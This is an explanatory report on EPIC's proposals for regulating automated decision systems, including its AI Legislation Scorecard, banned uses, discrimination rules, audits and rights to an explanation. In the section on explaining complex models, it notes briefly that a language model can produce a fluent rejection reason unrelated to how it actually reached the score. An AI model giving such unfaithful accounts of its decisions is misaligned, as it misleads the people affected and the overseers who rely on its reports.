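# Caitriona Fitzgerald and EPIC's proposals for algorithmic accountability

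## Who Caitriona Fitzgerald is and which automated decisions EPIC wants regulated

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), founded in 1994, is a nonprofit research and advocacy organization in Washington, D.C. It works on privacy and civil liberties through lawsuits, public records requests and lobbying for legislation. Part of that work concerns automated decisions, such as when a landlord's software scores a rental applicant or a state agency's software flags a food-aid recipient for possible fraud. EPIC wants laws that require the companies and agencies behind these decisions to test their systems, tell people about them and answer for the harm they cause.

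Caitriona Fitzgerald is EPIC's deputy director and policy director. According to EPIC's staff biography, *Caitriona Fitzgerald*, she has degrees in computer science and law and began her career on the staff of the Massachusetts Legislature. She was legal counsel to the committee on telecommunications, utilities and energy, and chief of staff to State Senator Barry Finegold, for whom she worked mostly on election law. She clerked at EPIC in 2007, joined full-time in 2015 and now leads the development of its policy agenda. She has testified before Congress and dozens of state legislatures. EPIC's president, the litigator Alan Butler, has led its case against federal attempts to override state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) recounts.

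### The scorecard and its authors

EPIC's fullest statement of what an AI law should contain is the AI Legislation Scorecard, a checklist it published on June 25, 2024. Legislators in at least 40 states had introduced hundreds of AI bills that session, and EPIC wanted a common standard for judging them. The checklist has ten headings, including definitions, banned uses, testing, individual rights and enforcement.

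Kara Williams, then a law fellow at EPIC, wrote *AI Legislation Scorecard* (2024), and the credits list Fitzgerald as one of five contributors. Williams drew on earlier frameworks, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management guide and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Fitzgerald probably agrees with the scorecard, since she runs the policy agenda, but its wording is Williams's and EPIC's.

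EPIC does not appear to have revised its *AI Legislation Scorecard* (2024) since its June release. The scorecard's web page still presents the original version, and EPIC's *New York Artificial Intelligence Act (S1169A) Memo of Support* (2025) cites the June 2024 edition as EPIC's list of essential provisions. Meanwhile, Colorado, which enacted the first broad state AI law in 2024, replaced it in May 2026 with a law that relies mainly on notice requirements. EPIC objected that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements," Broadband Breakfast reports.

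Williams has also given much of EPIC's testimony on state AI bills. In January 2025, she briefed a working group of more than 200 state lawmakers for EPIC. That February she delivered its testimony on Connecticut's S.B. 2, a bill on AI in important decisions about people, and in January 2026 she testified for EPIC on the New York AI Act. Another EPIC lawyer, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, testified at the New York City Council's hearing on AI in October 2026. Fitzgerald appeared for EPIC before Massachusetts legislators in April 2025 to discuss privacy bills. But she and Williams both signed EPIC's written testimony on Connecticut's S.B. 2 and on a similar Maryland bill in 2025.

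### What Fitzgerald told Massachusetts

Fitzgerald described the underlying problem in two earlier rounds of testimony to her home state's legislature. In October 2019, EPIC reported, she testified for two bills to create a state commission on "automated decision systems." Legislators were still considering such a commission in July 2023, when she testified for two new bills.

In EPIC's letter *Testimony on MA H64/S33* (2023), Fitzgerald wrote that software is replacing human decision-making across society with "little to no rules about testing these systems for accuracy, effectiveness, or bias." People lose jobs and housing as a result, and she thought the harm was greater when the government makes the decision. Her main example was the risk assessment used in criminal courts, a formula that purports to predict how a defendant will behave. Many of these formulas use age, sex, family background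 and employment, so two people who face the same charge may get different bail terms or sentences because of facts they cannot control. Neither can check the result, because the formula belongs to a vendor and open-records laws do not cover it.

Her request was modest compared with that complaint. She asked for a commission to catalogue the systems the state was using and draw up good practices with expert advice. A legislature can hardly set testing rules for software it does not know its agencies have. Vermont offered a precedent by setting up an AI task force in 2018 and, in 2022, requiring an inventory of every automated decision system the state government develops, uses or buys. Fitzgerald also acknowledged that AI techniques have value in a wide range of government programs.

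The letter goes further than Fitzgerald's evidence when it describes government systems as "unproven, inaccurate," and often simply not working. The first two charges are hard to reconcile, because if nobody has tested a system, nobody yet knows how inaccurate it is. The case for an inventory does not depend on claiming that the systems are inaccurate or don't work.

### The investigation in Washington, D.C.

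To show the legislators why an inventory mattered, Fitzgerald pointed to EPIC's own attempt to make one. EPIC had spent 14 months trying to find out which automated systems the District of Columbia's government used on its residents. Its researchers combined legal research and interviews with requests under freedom of information law, according to EPIC's announcement of the report (2022). They identified 29 systems at 20 agencies, a count that appears in EPIC's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The project page, EPIC's *Screened & Scored in D.C.*, lists them by agency and purpose. A few give the range:

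| System | Agency | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| RentGrow | Housing Authority | Predicts which housing applicants will not pay on time, to screen them out |
| Pondera FraudCaster | Department of Human Services | Gives food-aid recipients a fraud risk score |
| VI-SPDAT | Interagency Council on Homelessness | Helps caseworkers decide who gets housing assistance first |
| Risk Assessment Instrument | Pretrial services | Uses 43 factors to recommend release conditions for defendants |
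| EdScape | Deputy Mayor for Education | Presents charts and data to help decide where new schools are needed |

The investigation is good evidence of secrecy. EPIC, a specialist organization with lawyers, needed more than a year to compile the list, and four agencies, including the public schools, had still not answered its requests when it published the project page. The investigation is weaker evidence about whether the systems work, since EPIC's complaint was that the public cannot see enough to judge their accuracy. The records EPIC did obtain include a validation study and a report on predictive bias, both from 2019, so some testing had taken place.

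### System, developer, deployer, consequential use

EPIC defines automated decision-making systems by their function, as tools that analyze data to aid or replace human decision-making. The D.C. list therefore includes both a fraud score and a set of school-planning charts. Under this definition, a system can be a machine-learning model or a scoresheet. In the scorecard, EPIC also calls for definitions that cover both advanced AI and simple automation.

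Ben Winters, then counsel at EPIC, wrote in *What's in a name?* (2022) that a less complex system does not have "a lesser capacity to be harmful or inaccurate." The risk assessments in Fitzgerald's testimony support his point. A defendant is affected by which facts count against him and by how much, and a short formula can get both as wrong as a large model can.

The scorecard then divides responsibility between developers and deployers. A developer designs, creates, maintains, modifies or updates a system that goes to a deployer. A deployer uses the system to help make decisions, or offers it to the end user. If a software company builds a tenant-screening score and a landlord buys it, the company is the developer and the landlord is the deployer. A system may have several developers, and a landlord who builds their own score is both developer and deployer.

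Some of the scorecard's duties attach only to a *consequential use*, which many bills call "high-risk AI" or describe in terms of a "consequential decision." Deployers must notify people before such a use, for example, and people have a right to an explanation of the result. Other duties, such as the yearly audits and the limits on personal data, carry no such restriction in the text. Williams counts a use as consequential if it meets any one of three conditions:

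1. It has the potential to meaningfully affect a person's safety or well-being, including mental, emotional and reputational well-being.
2. Its outputs facilitate decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person's civil rights, civil liberties, privacy or equal opportunities.
3. Its outputs can affect a person's access to critical benefits, resources or services, or significantly change their price.

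The second and third conditions describe the familiar cases of jobs, loans, housing and medical care. The first is much wider because it does not require a decision about a person. Read literally, it would include a navigation app that might send a driver down a flooded road. The scorecard gives a bonus to bills that also cover uses that could affect the environment, critical infrastructure or elections.

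### A score that the reviewer nearly always follows

Software often advises a person who then signs the decision. Under the scorecard, a law must cover these cases too and must not be limited to systems that are the "sole" or "controlling" factor in a decision.

Suppose a landlord buys a tenant score but has a leasing agent make the final call, and over a year the agent departs from the score in two cases out of a hundred. A law that covers only scores used as the "sole" factor would not apply, because a human decided every case. Under a "controlling factor" law, the landlord would point to the two exceptions to argue that the score was not controlling. If the law applies only when the score changed the outcome, a rejected applicant has to show what the agent would have done without it, which she has almost no way of knowing. EPIC's definition covers this case because the score helped determine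 who got a home.

Fitzgerald and Williams argued for that result in both of their 2025 submissions. The Maryland bill, as introduced, covered systems "specifically intended to autonomously make" a consequential decision. They wrote in EPIC's *(Maryland) S.B. 936* that a developer could avoid coverage by adding a line to its terms of service saying that the product was not meant to replace human judgment. In Connecticut, EPIC (2025) warned that a company could have an employee rubber-stamp the software's recommendations and then claim that a human had decided. Fitzgerald and Williams proposed that the Connecticut law cover any output that "assists in making" a consequential decision or that a company uses as a basis for one "in whole or in part."

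As evidence, they cited psychological research by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot for the finding that AI systems influence people more than those people realize. That supports the mechanism, though the research dealt with perceptual, emotional and social judgments, and decisions in a leasing office may differ. They also cited New York City's Local Law 144, which requires an annual bias audit of hiring software that "substantially" assists or replaces an employer's discretion. Researchers looked at 391 employers and found that fewer than 20 had posted the required audit reports or notices. The researchers attributed this partly to a definition that let employers decide whether the law applied to them. An employer with no posting may have broken the law or may not have used such software, so the count does not measure evasion. Outsiders cannot tell which is the case, and that makes the law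 hard to enforce.

EPIC's rule has the drawback of treating very different uses of a score alike. The agent who follows the score 98 times in 100 may be deferring to it, or may check each file carefully and usually agree. "Assists" covers both, as well as an agent who glances at the score and gives it almost no weight. EPIC accepts this to keep companies from judging for themselves how much they rely on software.

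### A spreadsheet that ranks applicants

An employer that uses no AI might rank job applicants in a spreadsheet by taking each person's test mark, adding two points for each year of experience and subtracting three for each recent month out of work. An applicant with a test mark of 80, five years' experience and no gap would score 90. Another with a mark of 88, the same experience and six recent months out of work would score 80. If the employer interviews only people who score above 85, the second applicant would miss out despite having the better test mark. The six months might have been due to an illness or the birth of a child.

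Under the scorecard, this spreadsheet is an automated decision-making system in a consequential use, and the employer is both its developer and its deployer. A spreadsheet that only stored the applicants' addresses would not qualify. S.B. 5116, a Washington State bill that Winters cited as an example, makes a similar distinction for public agencies. It lists spreadsheets and calculators among its exclusions, but only as examples of tools that do not "automate, aid, or replace" decisions about people's welfare or rights. The D.C. Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act, which EPIC supported, instead referred to "machine learning, artificial intelligence, or similar techniques," which probably does not include a weighted sum of three columns.

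The spreadsheet is also the best example for EPIC's critics, because a small employer that wrote one formula would need the same testing and yearly independent audits that the scorecard would require of a company selling hiring software to thousands of firms. *Automated Decision-Making Systems*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, objected to state bills that apply general definitions and remedies to tools as different as traffic forecasting and employment screening. It urged lawmakers to avoid a "one size fits all" definition and name the specific systems they mean. Matthew Mittelsteadt, of the libertarian Cato Institute, warned the Massachusetts technology committee that overly burdensome AI rules could create risks for the consumers they were meant to protect.

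EPIC concedes part of this. Winters wrote that a broad definition might require compliance from organizations that use simple tools, but he thought it was still worthwhile. He advised pairing a broad general definition with narrower categories for special treatment, such as bans. *Specific Terms for Specific Risks* (Williams and Winters, 2025) comes even closer to the critics' position, arguing that "AI" is too vague a term for legislation and that a law should identify a type of technology, a setting or a harm.

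Their main reply is that the rules would be limited to high-stakes decisions. Washington State considered another bill on automated decisions in 2026, and Williams told *Inside AI Policy* (2026) that it would reach "only a small fraction of AI use cases." It applied where AI was a substantial factor in a decision about a listed subject, such as employment, housing, health care or criminal justice. That is a fair answer for the Washington bill, but it works less well for the scorecard, whose first condition has no such list. Williams also reassured readers that the bill applied only when AI was "a main factor" in a decision, yet a year earlier she and Fitzgerald had asked Maryland to drop a "principal basis" test because it would miss most of the ways companies use AI. A closed list of decisions would exempt the navigation app but wouldn't help the employer with the spreadsheet, who could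 get relief only from lighter duties or from the kind of threshold that EPIC regards as a loophole.

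## Banned uses and the prohibition on algorithmic discrimination

EPIC wants AI laws to ban some uses outright and to ban discriminatory results. An outright ban might stop a shop from running face recognition on its customers, however well the software performs. A ban on discriminatory results would let an employer use any hiring software that does not discriminate. An outright ban makes sense only if the use is nearly always bad, while a ban on discriminatory results requires a reliable way to recognize discrimination.

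### The four uses on EPIC's list

Williams lists four uses that a law should ban at a minimum. The scorecard leaves them undefined, but in ordinary usage they mean roughly the following:

- **Emotion or attribute recognition:** software that infers a person's feelings, or traits such as sex or ethnicity, from their face, voice or body.
- **Social scoring:** rating people's general trustworthiness from their behavior in unrelated parts of life.
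- **One-to-many facial recognition:** comparing one face with a database of many to find out whose it is. Unlocking a phone is one-to-one, because the phone checks only for its owner.
- **Nonconsensual deepfakes:** realistic fabricated images, video or audio of a real person who did not agree to it.

The scorecard also calls for a process, or an agency with rulemaking power, to add to the list. A technology or use would qualify if it does not work as intended or advertised, or if it can work but is "more likely than not to cause harm."

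Both tests need more detail than EPIC gives. Almost no software works every time, so a regulator would have to choose an error rate that counts as failure. The harm test requires only that the probability of harm be above one half, and doesn't account for how bad the harm is or how much good the system does. Read literally, the test would ban a system with a 60% chance of annoying someone but not one with a 10% chance of killing someone.

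### A missing child and a drowsy driver

Police who compare a photo of a missing six-year-old with thousands of faces in railway station footage are using one-to-many facial recognition, and the scorecard's ban on it has no exception for missing people. Williams wrote the scorecard mainly for commercial AI, but she says government agencies should meet the same standards where applicable.

If EPIC's list of banned uses did not already cover a police face-recognition search for a named child, it is unclear that the search would qualify for a ban. If the software wrongly flagged one face in 10,000, a search of 100,000 faces would produce about ten false alarms, which an officer could check in minutes. The software would still be useful even though nearly all its alarms would be wrong. The harm would also be small if the police then deleted the other faces. But the police would now have a system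 that can find anyone, and they might use it next to search for a protester. EPIC's ban is easier to defend if the harm includes what the system makes possible, rather than only this search. A legislature could instead allow a search for one named child with a judge's approval. That law would fall short of EPIC's minimum, but it would still prevent most of the surveillance that a ban is meant to stop.

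It is unclear from the scorecard whether a ban would cover a camera that watches a driver's eyelids and sounds an alarm when they droop. Drowsiness is not an emotion, but it might be an "attribute." The European Union's AI Act avoids this ambiguity by excluding physical states such as fatigue from its definition of emotion recognition. The camera would probably pass both of EPIC's tests for new bans, since engineers can measure whether it detects sleepiness and a false alarm only makes it beep. If a trucking company used the same camera's records to decide whom to fire, the harm would be much greater. A ban should therefore name the use as well as the technology, as Williams and Winters recommended in 2025.

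### Face recognition has improved unevenly

In *Statement of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (2022), Fitzgerald cited two findings on error rates to Congress in support of a federal privacy bill that never passed. A 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that face recognition systems were up to 100 times more likely to return a false positive (a match between two different people) for non-white people than for white people. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found error rates of 34.7% for dark-skinned women and 0.8% for light-skinned men in three commercial products.

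Fitzgerald presented both as evidence about facial recognition, but *Gender Shades* tested whether software could label a face as male or female. It is therefore evidence about attribute recognition and has little bearing on how often police software picks out the wrong person.

Even in 2019, the gap between groups varied by product. NIST expected the most accurate algorithms to have smaller gaps. It noted in a summary reposted by Explore AI Ethics (2019) that some highly accurate one-to-many algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives.

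Demographic differences in false-positive rates still range widely. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025, last updated in December) describes a test in which algorithms search a database of about 350,000 people born in four regions. NIST highlights one result in which the false-positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that for Eastern European women, and another in which the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high. At the low end, NIST highlights rates no more than 3 times those for Eastern European women.

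Some of the 200-fold gap comes from the makeup of the database. It held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman could be falsely matched with about 3.4 times as many women from her own region. If false matches happen mostly within such groups, a gap of roughly 60 times remains. Group size cannot explain the gap for West African women, because the database held only 10,675 of them. NIST warns that these ratios do not carry over to other databases. Its test photos show only adults, so the results are a poor guide to a search for a missing child.

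According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false positives arise mainly because faces resemble each other, and they occur even in pristine photos. Better cameras will therefore not close the gap between demographic groups. An algorithm can be worse at telling people apart when its training data underrepresented their group. An operator can reduce false positives by requiring a closer resemblance before the system reports a match, but this increases missed matches for everyone.

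Better accuracy weakens the argument that face recognition is too biased to use. If some vendors can keep the gap to a factor of 3, a legislature could require that level of performance instead of banning the technology. That requirement would not have prevented every wrongful arrest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to misidentification, as of March 2026. Without a count of searches, this figure can't be used to calculate an error rate. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant and spent 11 hours in detention for a carjacking, although the footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Better software might have avoided the match, but an officer could also have ruled her out by watching the footage.

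The objection to surveillance still holds when a system is accurate, and probably becomes stronger, because a system that never erred would let a shop or a government identify everyone who walked past. EPIC's ban applies whatever the error rate, so it has to rest mainly on that objection.

### A hiring tool with a ratio of 0.70

EPIC wants a flat prohibition on algorithmic discrimination in uses that remain legal. Williams defines it as using a system in a way that discriminates "in treatment or effect," or otherwise denies people equal enjoyment of goods, services or opportunities, on the basis of a protected trait. A hiring formula that subtracts points from women discriminates in treatment. One that subtracts points for months out of work applies the same rule to everyone, but it may discriminate in effect if more women than men have taken time off to raise children.

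The scorecard's protected traits include income level. Read literally, this could stop a lender from considering whether an applicant earns enough to repay a loan. EPIC presumably does not want that, but its definition has no exception for a good business reason, only for identifying or preventing discrimination and for increasing diversity and inclusion.

Williams adds that "a duty of care alone is not sufficient." Colorado's 2024 law relied on such a duty, requiring developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A company that took reasonable care could comply even if its system discriminated.

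If a hiring tool passes 600 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 420 of 1,000 in another, the second group's pass rate is 70% of the first's. Under the four-fifths guideline, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80% generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact." The tool would have to pass 480 people in the second group to reach 80%.

The guideline is a rule of thumb for enforcement agencies and does not bind courts. Courts apply Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. Congress amended it in 1991 to set out when an unintended effect is unlawful. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still sue.

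The ratio is a reason to investigate. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap is about eight times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With only ten in each group, a single extra pass in the second group could raise the ratio from 0.67 (four passes against six) to 0.83. Even in the large sample, the ratio does not prove that the tool used the protected trait or that its criteria are irrelevant to the job. If the job requires a nursing license and fewer people in the second group have one, the tool may be working properly. A tool with a ratio above 0.80 could still be unfair, for example by rejecting every applicant who uses a wheelchair.

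The same numbers lead to different outcomes under different rules:

| Rule | What decides the case | Likely outcome for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on intentional discrimination only | Whether someone used the trait or meant to exclude the group | Wins unless there is evidence beyond the ratio |
| Title VII's rule on effects | Whether the tool is job-related and necessary, and whether the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative | Loses if it cannot justify the tool |
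| Duty of care | Whether the employer took reasonable steps against foreseeable discrimination | Wins if it tested and monitored the tool properly |
| EPIC's prohibition | Whether the tool discriminated in treatment or effect | Probably loses, however careful it was |

The scorecard does not explain why a duty of care is too weak, but the example suggests a reason. An employer might have tested the tool on last year's applicants, found a ratio of 0.92 and reasonably decided to use it. That care would not help the people wrongly rejected this year. They would also have to find out what testing the employer did, and the employer has little reason to tell them.

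EPIC's rule, by contrast, might punish employers even when the job really does require a license. A court might read Title VII's defense for job-related criteria into the word "discriminates," but a legislature would do better to write the defense into the law.

### Existing law and the fear of quotas

In April 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block Colorado's 2024 law. Most of the objections in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) would also apply to a law based on EPIC's model. xAI argued that Colorado didn't need the law because the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the state's existing anti-discrimination statute already prohibit intentional discrimination in the same kinds of decisions.

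EPIC agrees with much of this. Williams writes that AI companies must follow the same laws as everyone else and that many of those laws already offer a remedy. But a ban on intentional discrimination would not cover a hiring tool that unintentionally passed one group less often than another. xAI's complaint cites lawsuits over unintended effects, including *Mobley v. Workday*, about hiring software, and *Louis v. SafeRent*, about tenant screening. Either the law supports those suits, and Colorado's rule was less of a departure than xAI claimed, or existing law leaves a gap. In both cases, a rejected applicant rarely knows other people's pass rates and so may not know that she has a claim. This supports testing and disclosure at least as much as it supports a new prohibition.

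The Justice Department, which joined the case on xAI's side, argued that liability for effects pushes companies toward quotas. It wrote, in a passage quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, that companies would adjust their systems to eliminate disparities until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance." xAI warned that developers might overcorrect and cause the discrimination the law was meant to prevent.

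This would happen only if a gap in results created liability by itself. It probably did not in Colorado, where the law covered only "unlawful" differences and required only reasonable care. EPIC's prohibition is more likely to have this effect because it states no defense for a justified gap.

The objection also assumes that adjusting results by group is the easiest way to comply. The employer in the example could pass 60 more people from the second group, but Title VII has banned separate cutoffs by race or sex since 1991. A lawful fix would be to drop a criterion that does little to predict performance, such as the penalty for months out of work. If that raised the second group's passes to 500 and left the first group's at 600, the ratio would be 0.83. The objection is stronger when the criterion does predict performance, because the employer would have to give up useful information or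 risk a lawsuit. A defense for job-related criteria would remove most of that pressure.

### The constitutional case against Colorado

xAI's First Amendment claim treats Grok's output as the company's own speech. On that view, Colorado was forcing xAI to change what it says to suit the state's opinions about race, which a state can rarely do. The claim is stronger for a chatbot's essay on racial justice than for a score that decides who gets an apartment. A landlord who turns a tenant away because of her race has broken the law even though he did it in words, and using a number instead should make no difference.

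Grok can write essays, but xAI says that personnel departments can also use it to screen resumes and mortgage brokers can use it to speed up underwriting. The company also complained that Colorado's law would cover an AI-made spreadsheet of clerkship applicants' names, schools and grades. A law that regulated only the employer's decision would avoid much of the problem of regulating speech, but EPIC wants the prohibition to cover developers as well.

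Bans on deepfakes restrict images directly, so they face a more obvious First Amendment challenge. xAI has sued over a Minnesota law that bans technology that generates realistic nude images of people and sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. In September 2026 a federal court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the court did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits. xAI has appealed.

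The equal protection claim against Colorado concerns an exemption in its 2024 law, which allowed expanding a pool of applicants or customers to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." xAI argued that this permitted racial preferences without the strong justification that the Constitution requires, and that the legislature had made no findings to support it. Colorado could reply that advertising a job more widely expands the pool without choosing anyone by race. EPIC's exemption would be harder to defend because it covers any use that increases diversity and inclusion. A legislature could delete the exemption and keep the prohibition on discrimination.

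Deleting it would not satisfy the Justice Department (2026), which also objects to requiring companies to prevent unintended effects on groups defined by race or sex. It argues that a company can do this only by taking those traits into account. If courts accepted that argument, Title VII's rule on effects would also be at risk, since employers check their hiring by race and sex to comply with it.

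No court has ruled on any of this in the Colorado case. On April 27, 2026, a magistrate judge approved a pause that both sides wanted. Colorado's attorney general may not enforce the 2024 law, or any replacement passed in that session, over violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days of when the state adopts final rules. Colorado proposed rules on August 11 and scheduled a hearing for October 26 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The docket showed no request or ruling as of November 16.

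The court may never rule on xAI's claims. The replacement law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops the duty of care, and EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that this may make some or all of the claims moot. The next state to pass a prohibition like EPIC's would then face the same constitutional arguments without a ruling to guide it.

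## Impact assessments, audits and individual rights

A ban on discriminatory results has little effect unless someone measures the results. EPIC wants companies to do this through impact assessments and audits, and wants people to be able to challenge decisions about themselves. An impact assessment is a documented study of how a system works and whom it might harm. An audit checks the system against set criteria. In *Assessing the Assessments*, a study EPIC published in June 2025, Tobin-Miyaji distinguishes the two mainly by timing. An assessment should start early enough to change the design, while an audit often comes after the developer has built the system.

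The scorecard requires impact assessments and audits to cover the same minimum contents, including the training data, the system's inputs and logic, its errors, foreseeable misuses and the results of any bias tests. The formal difference is that a company may write its own assessment, but an independent auditor with qualifications relevant to the sector must carry out the audit.

### One hiring tool under EPIC's procedure

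Suppose a software company sells a resume-screening model to a retailer. Before the retailer can use it, the developer must supply test results showing that the model works for its intended purpose. It must also supply a positive impact assessment, with proof that using the model does not cause algorithmic discrimination. No developer can prove that in advance, because it can test the model on past applicants but not on the people who will apply to this retailer. Tobin-Miyaji similarly argues that every deployer needs its own assessment, because the training data will fit each population differently. A legislature would do better to ask for evidence of thorough testing.

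The retailer then needs a plan for testing the model while it is in use. The retailer must tell applicants about the model early enough for them to opt out, and give them a plain-language summary of the test results and training data. Both companies must also post such a summary on their websites and in a central repository. The retailer must repeat the assessment and the audit at least once a year, and whenever the model, its data or its setting changes materially. Using a model built for hiring cashiers to choose managers would presumably count as a material change. Both companies must send the results to the regulator without waiting for a request, and keep them for five years.

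If an assessment finds "signs of bias," the retailer must stop using the model until it has dealt with the bias, or retire the model if it can't. If the model fails an audit, the retailer must also report the failure to the regulator. The developer must warn its other customers about any failures or signs of bias.

The scorecard sets no threshold for what counts as a sign of bias. If every applicant in two groups of 50 had a 50% chance of passing, the lower pass rate would still fall below four-fifths of the higher one about a quarter of the time, by chance. A retailer that compared several small groups every year would keep pausing a fair tool. A statute should therefore specify how large and how certain a gap must be to count as a sign of bias. The retailer also needs people ready to screen resumes by hand, because a pause must not cut applicants off from jobs. The scorecard doesn't require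 it to check whether those people are less biased than the model.

### What a rejected applicant could demand

In the spreadsheet example, the rejected applicant scored 80 against a cutoff of 85. EPIC would give her a right to the result and an explanation specific enough to show whether the employer used wrong or incomplete information. Here the employer could explain in one line that she lost three points for each of six months out of work. If she had been out of work for only two, correcting the entry would raise her score to 92 and get her an interview. She could also ask for a person to review the decision.

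The employer may have filled the job by the time she finds the mistake. The scorecard sets no deadline for the explanation and doesn't specify what the employer owes her if the job has been filled.

She could have opted out at the start. A person would then have decided, and the rule would have barred the employer from leaving her worse off for opting out. That requirement is demanding because, if the software ranks every applicant in an hour and a human reviewer needs three weeks, the employer has to hold the job open or break the rule.

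An explanation can also be clear but useless. Tobin-Miyaji describes a Deaf, Indigenous woman who applied for a position at Intuit and had to use HireVue's video interview system, which automatically transcribes speech. She didn't get the position and was advised to improve her oral communication. Speech recognition often works badly for Deaf speakers, so she needed to know whether the transcript was accurate. EPIC (2025) reports that Williams asked Maryland legislators to add a right to an explanation after a decision, but that right would do little to help applicants if this kind of feedback satisfied it.

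### Explaining a complex model

The scorecard bars "unexplainable/uninterpretable" systems from consequential uses without defining either word. The spreadsheet passes easily, but a large neural network computes its score from millions or billions of numbers, and an applicant could read them all without learning why she was rejected.

If "explainable" means that a person can follow the calculation, the rule would keep most modern AI models out of hiring, lending and medicine. It would exclude almost nothing if the company only has to offer a reason, because a language model can write a fluent reason for any rejection, and that reason may have little to do with how the model produced the score.

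Another kind of explanation is a counterfactual, in which the company changes one fact about the applicant and runs the model again. If removing the gap in her employment turns a rejection into a pass, the gap mattered. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses this method to look for bias in individual hiring decisions. It recommends sending flagged cases to a person, since the detector can make mistakes. But a counterfactual doesn't explain why the model penalizes gaps. Many other changes might also have reversed the result, and the company could choose to report the least embarrassing one.

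Under EPIC's standard, an explanation must let the applicant tell whether the decision relied on bad information. A company could meet this standard by showing her the facts the model used and which of them, when changed, altered the result. *Pramana* (2026) argues for a similar record for each candidate, listing what the system claimed and the source it relied on. EPIC's standard suggests a workable test, in which a company could use a complex model if it could produce such a record and would otherwise have to choose a simpler one.

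In medicine, the stricter reading would harm some patients. Suppose a readable formula catches 80 of every 100 tumors and an unreadable model catches 95, with no more false alarms. Most patients would probably give up the explanation for the better detection. The case for explanations is stronger in hiring, where mistakes are rarely discovered. A missed tumor eventually becomes apparent, but an employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done.

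### Whether a human reviewer would catch the mistake

EPIC wants laws to cover software that merely advises a person, because people defer to software. If they do, a human reviewer is a weak remedy for a software error, which makes EPIC's position on human review a little awkward.

Tobin-Miyaji cites an experimental study by Eric Bogert, Aaron Schecter and Richard Watson (2021), which found that people rely more on algorithms than on other people's views as a task gets harder. She also cites a survey of more than 400 California landlords, almost two-thirds of whom received tenant reports with a score or recommendation. These landlords often relied heavily on the score instead of studying the report itself.

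This is evidence that reviewers rely on the score, which is sensible when the score is accurate, but it doesn't measure how many wrong scores they correct. An employer could measure that by mixing files with known errors into the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch, and a law could require this test. Reading the application before seeing the score would probably also help reviewers.

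### The box-checking problem

In June 2022, Fitzgerald asked Congress to strengthen the algorithmic impact assessments that a proposed federal privacy bill would require, "so they do not simply become box-checking exercises." She wanted companies to explain how they had developed each algorithm, what data they had trained it on, and its expected purposes and capabilities.

Fitzgerald relied on the legal scholar Ari Waldman for both the promise and the danger of assessments. In *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making* (2019), Waldman wrote that assessments, explanations and human appeals bring opaque systems closer to "more familiar, and more accountable, decision-making regimes." For her warning, Fitzgerald cited a passage in the same article that draws on Lauren Edelman's work on "symbolic civil rights." She also cited Waldman's book *Industry Unbound* (2021) as showing that many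 privacy assessments under European data protection law had become little more than checkbox forms.

Her three additions don't solve that problem, because a company can complete them as mechanically as the other items. The scorecard goes further by bringing in outside auditors and sending the results to a regulator.

EPIC's 2025 study drew on two years of taking part in California's privacy rulemaking, holding public events and comparing laws in the United States and abroad. It surveys laws and makes recommendations, but does not measure whether assessments reduce harm. Tobin-Miyaji counted at least 17 states that required some form of assessment. Fifteen of them required little more than weighing benefits against risks, and she concluded that no jurisdiction had an ideal framework. Her 11 recommended components include input from the people affected, routine submission to a regulator and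 assessors with relevant expertise, who should be independent for large or risky uses.

Her examples show how a company can comply with a check in form only. HireVue announced in 2021 that an independent audit had found no bias in its software. It then restricted access to the audit, which covered a narrow use and left out facial analysis. In California, a November 2024 draft of the state's rules would have prohibited any data processing whose privacy risks outweighed its benefits. By May 2025, the prohibition had become a stated "goal." Companies would routinely send the agency only a sworn statement that they had done their assessments, along with basic facts such as how many they had done and what types of data were involved.

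Tobin-Miyaji would accept a detailed public summary of a company's assessment, with the full version going to the regulator. She doesn't favor publishing the whole assessment, because a company that expects the public to read it may avoid writing down the worst risks.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the closest thing so far to a trial of mandatory audits and disclosure. Employers that use automated hiring tools must have them independently audited each year for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' pass rates, so an employer can comply even if the audit finds a large disparity.

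The low count of postings among 391 employers comes from *Null Compliance* (2024). In late 2023, 155 trained students searched the employers' websites as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Even among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, they found only 14 audits and 12 notices. The researchers also wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had chosen not to use such software for New York jobs, which is a change in conduct, but nobody knows whether its applicants fared better.

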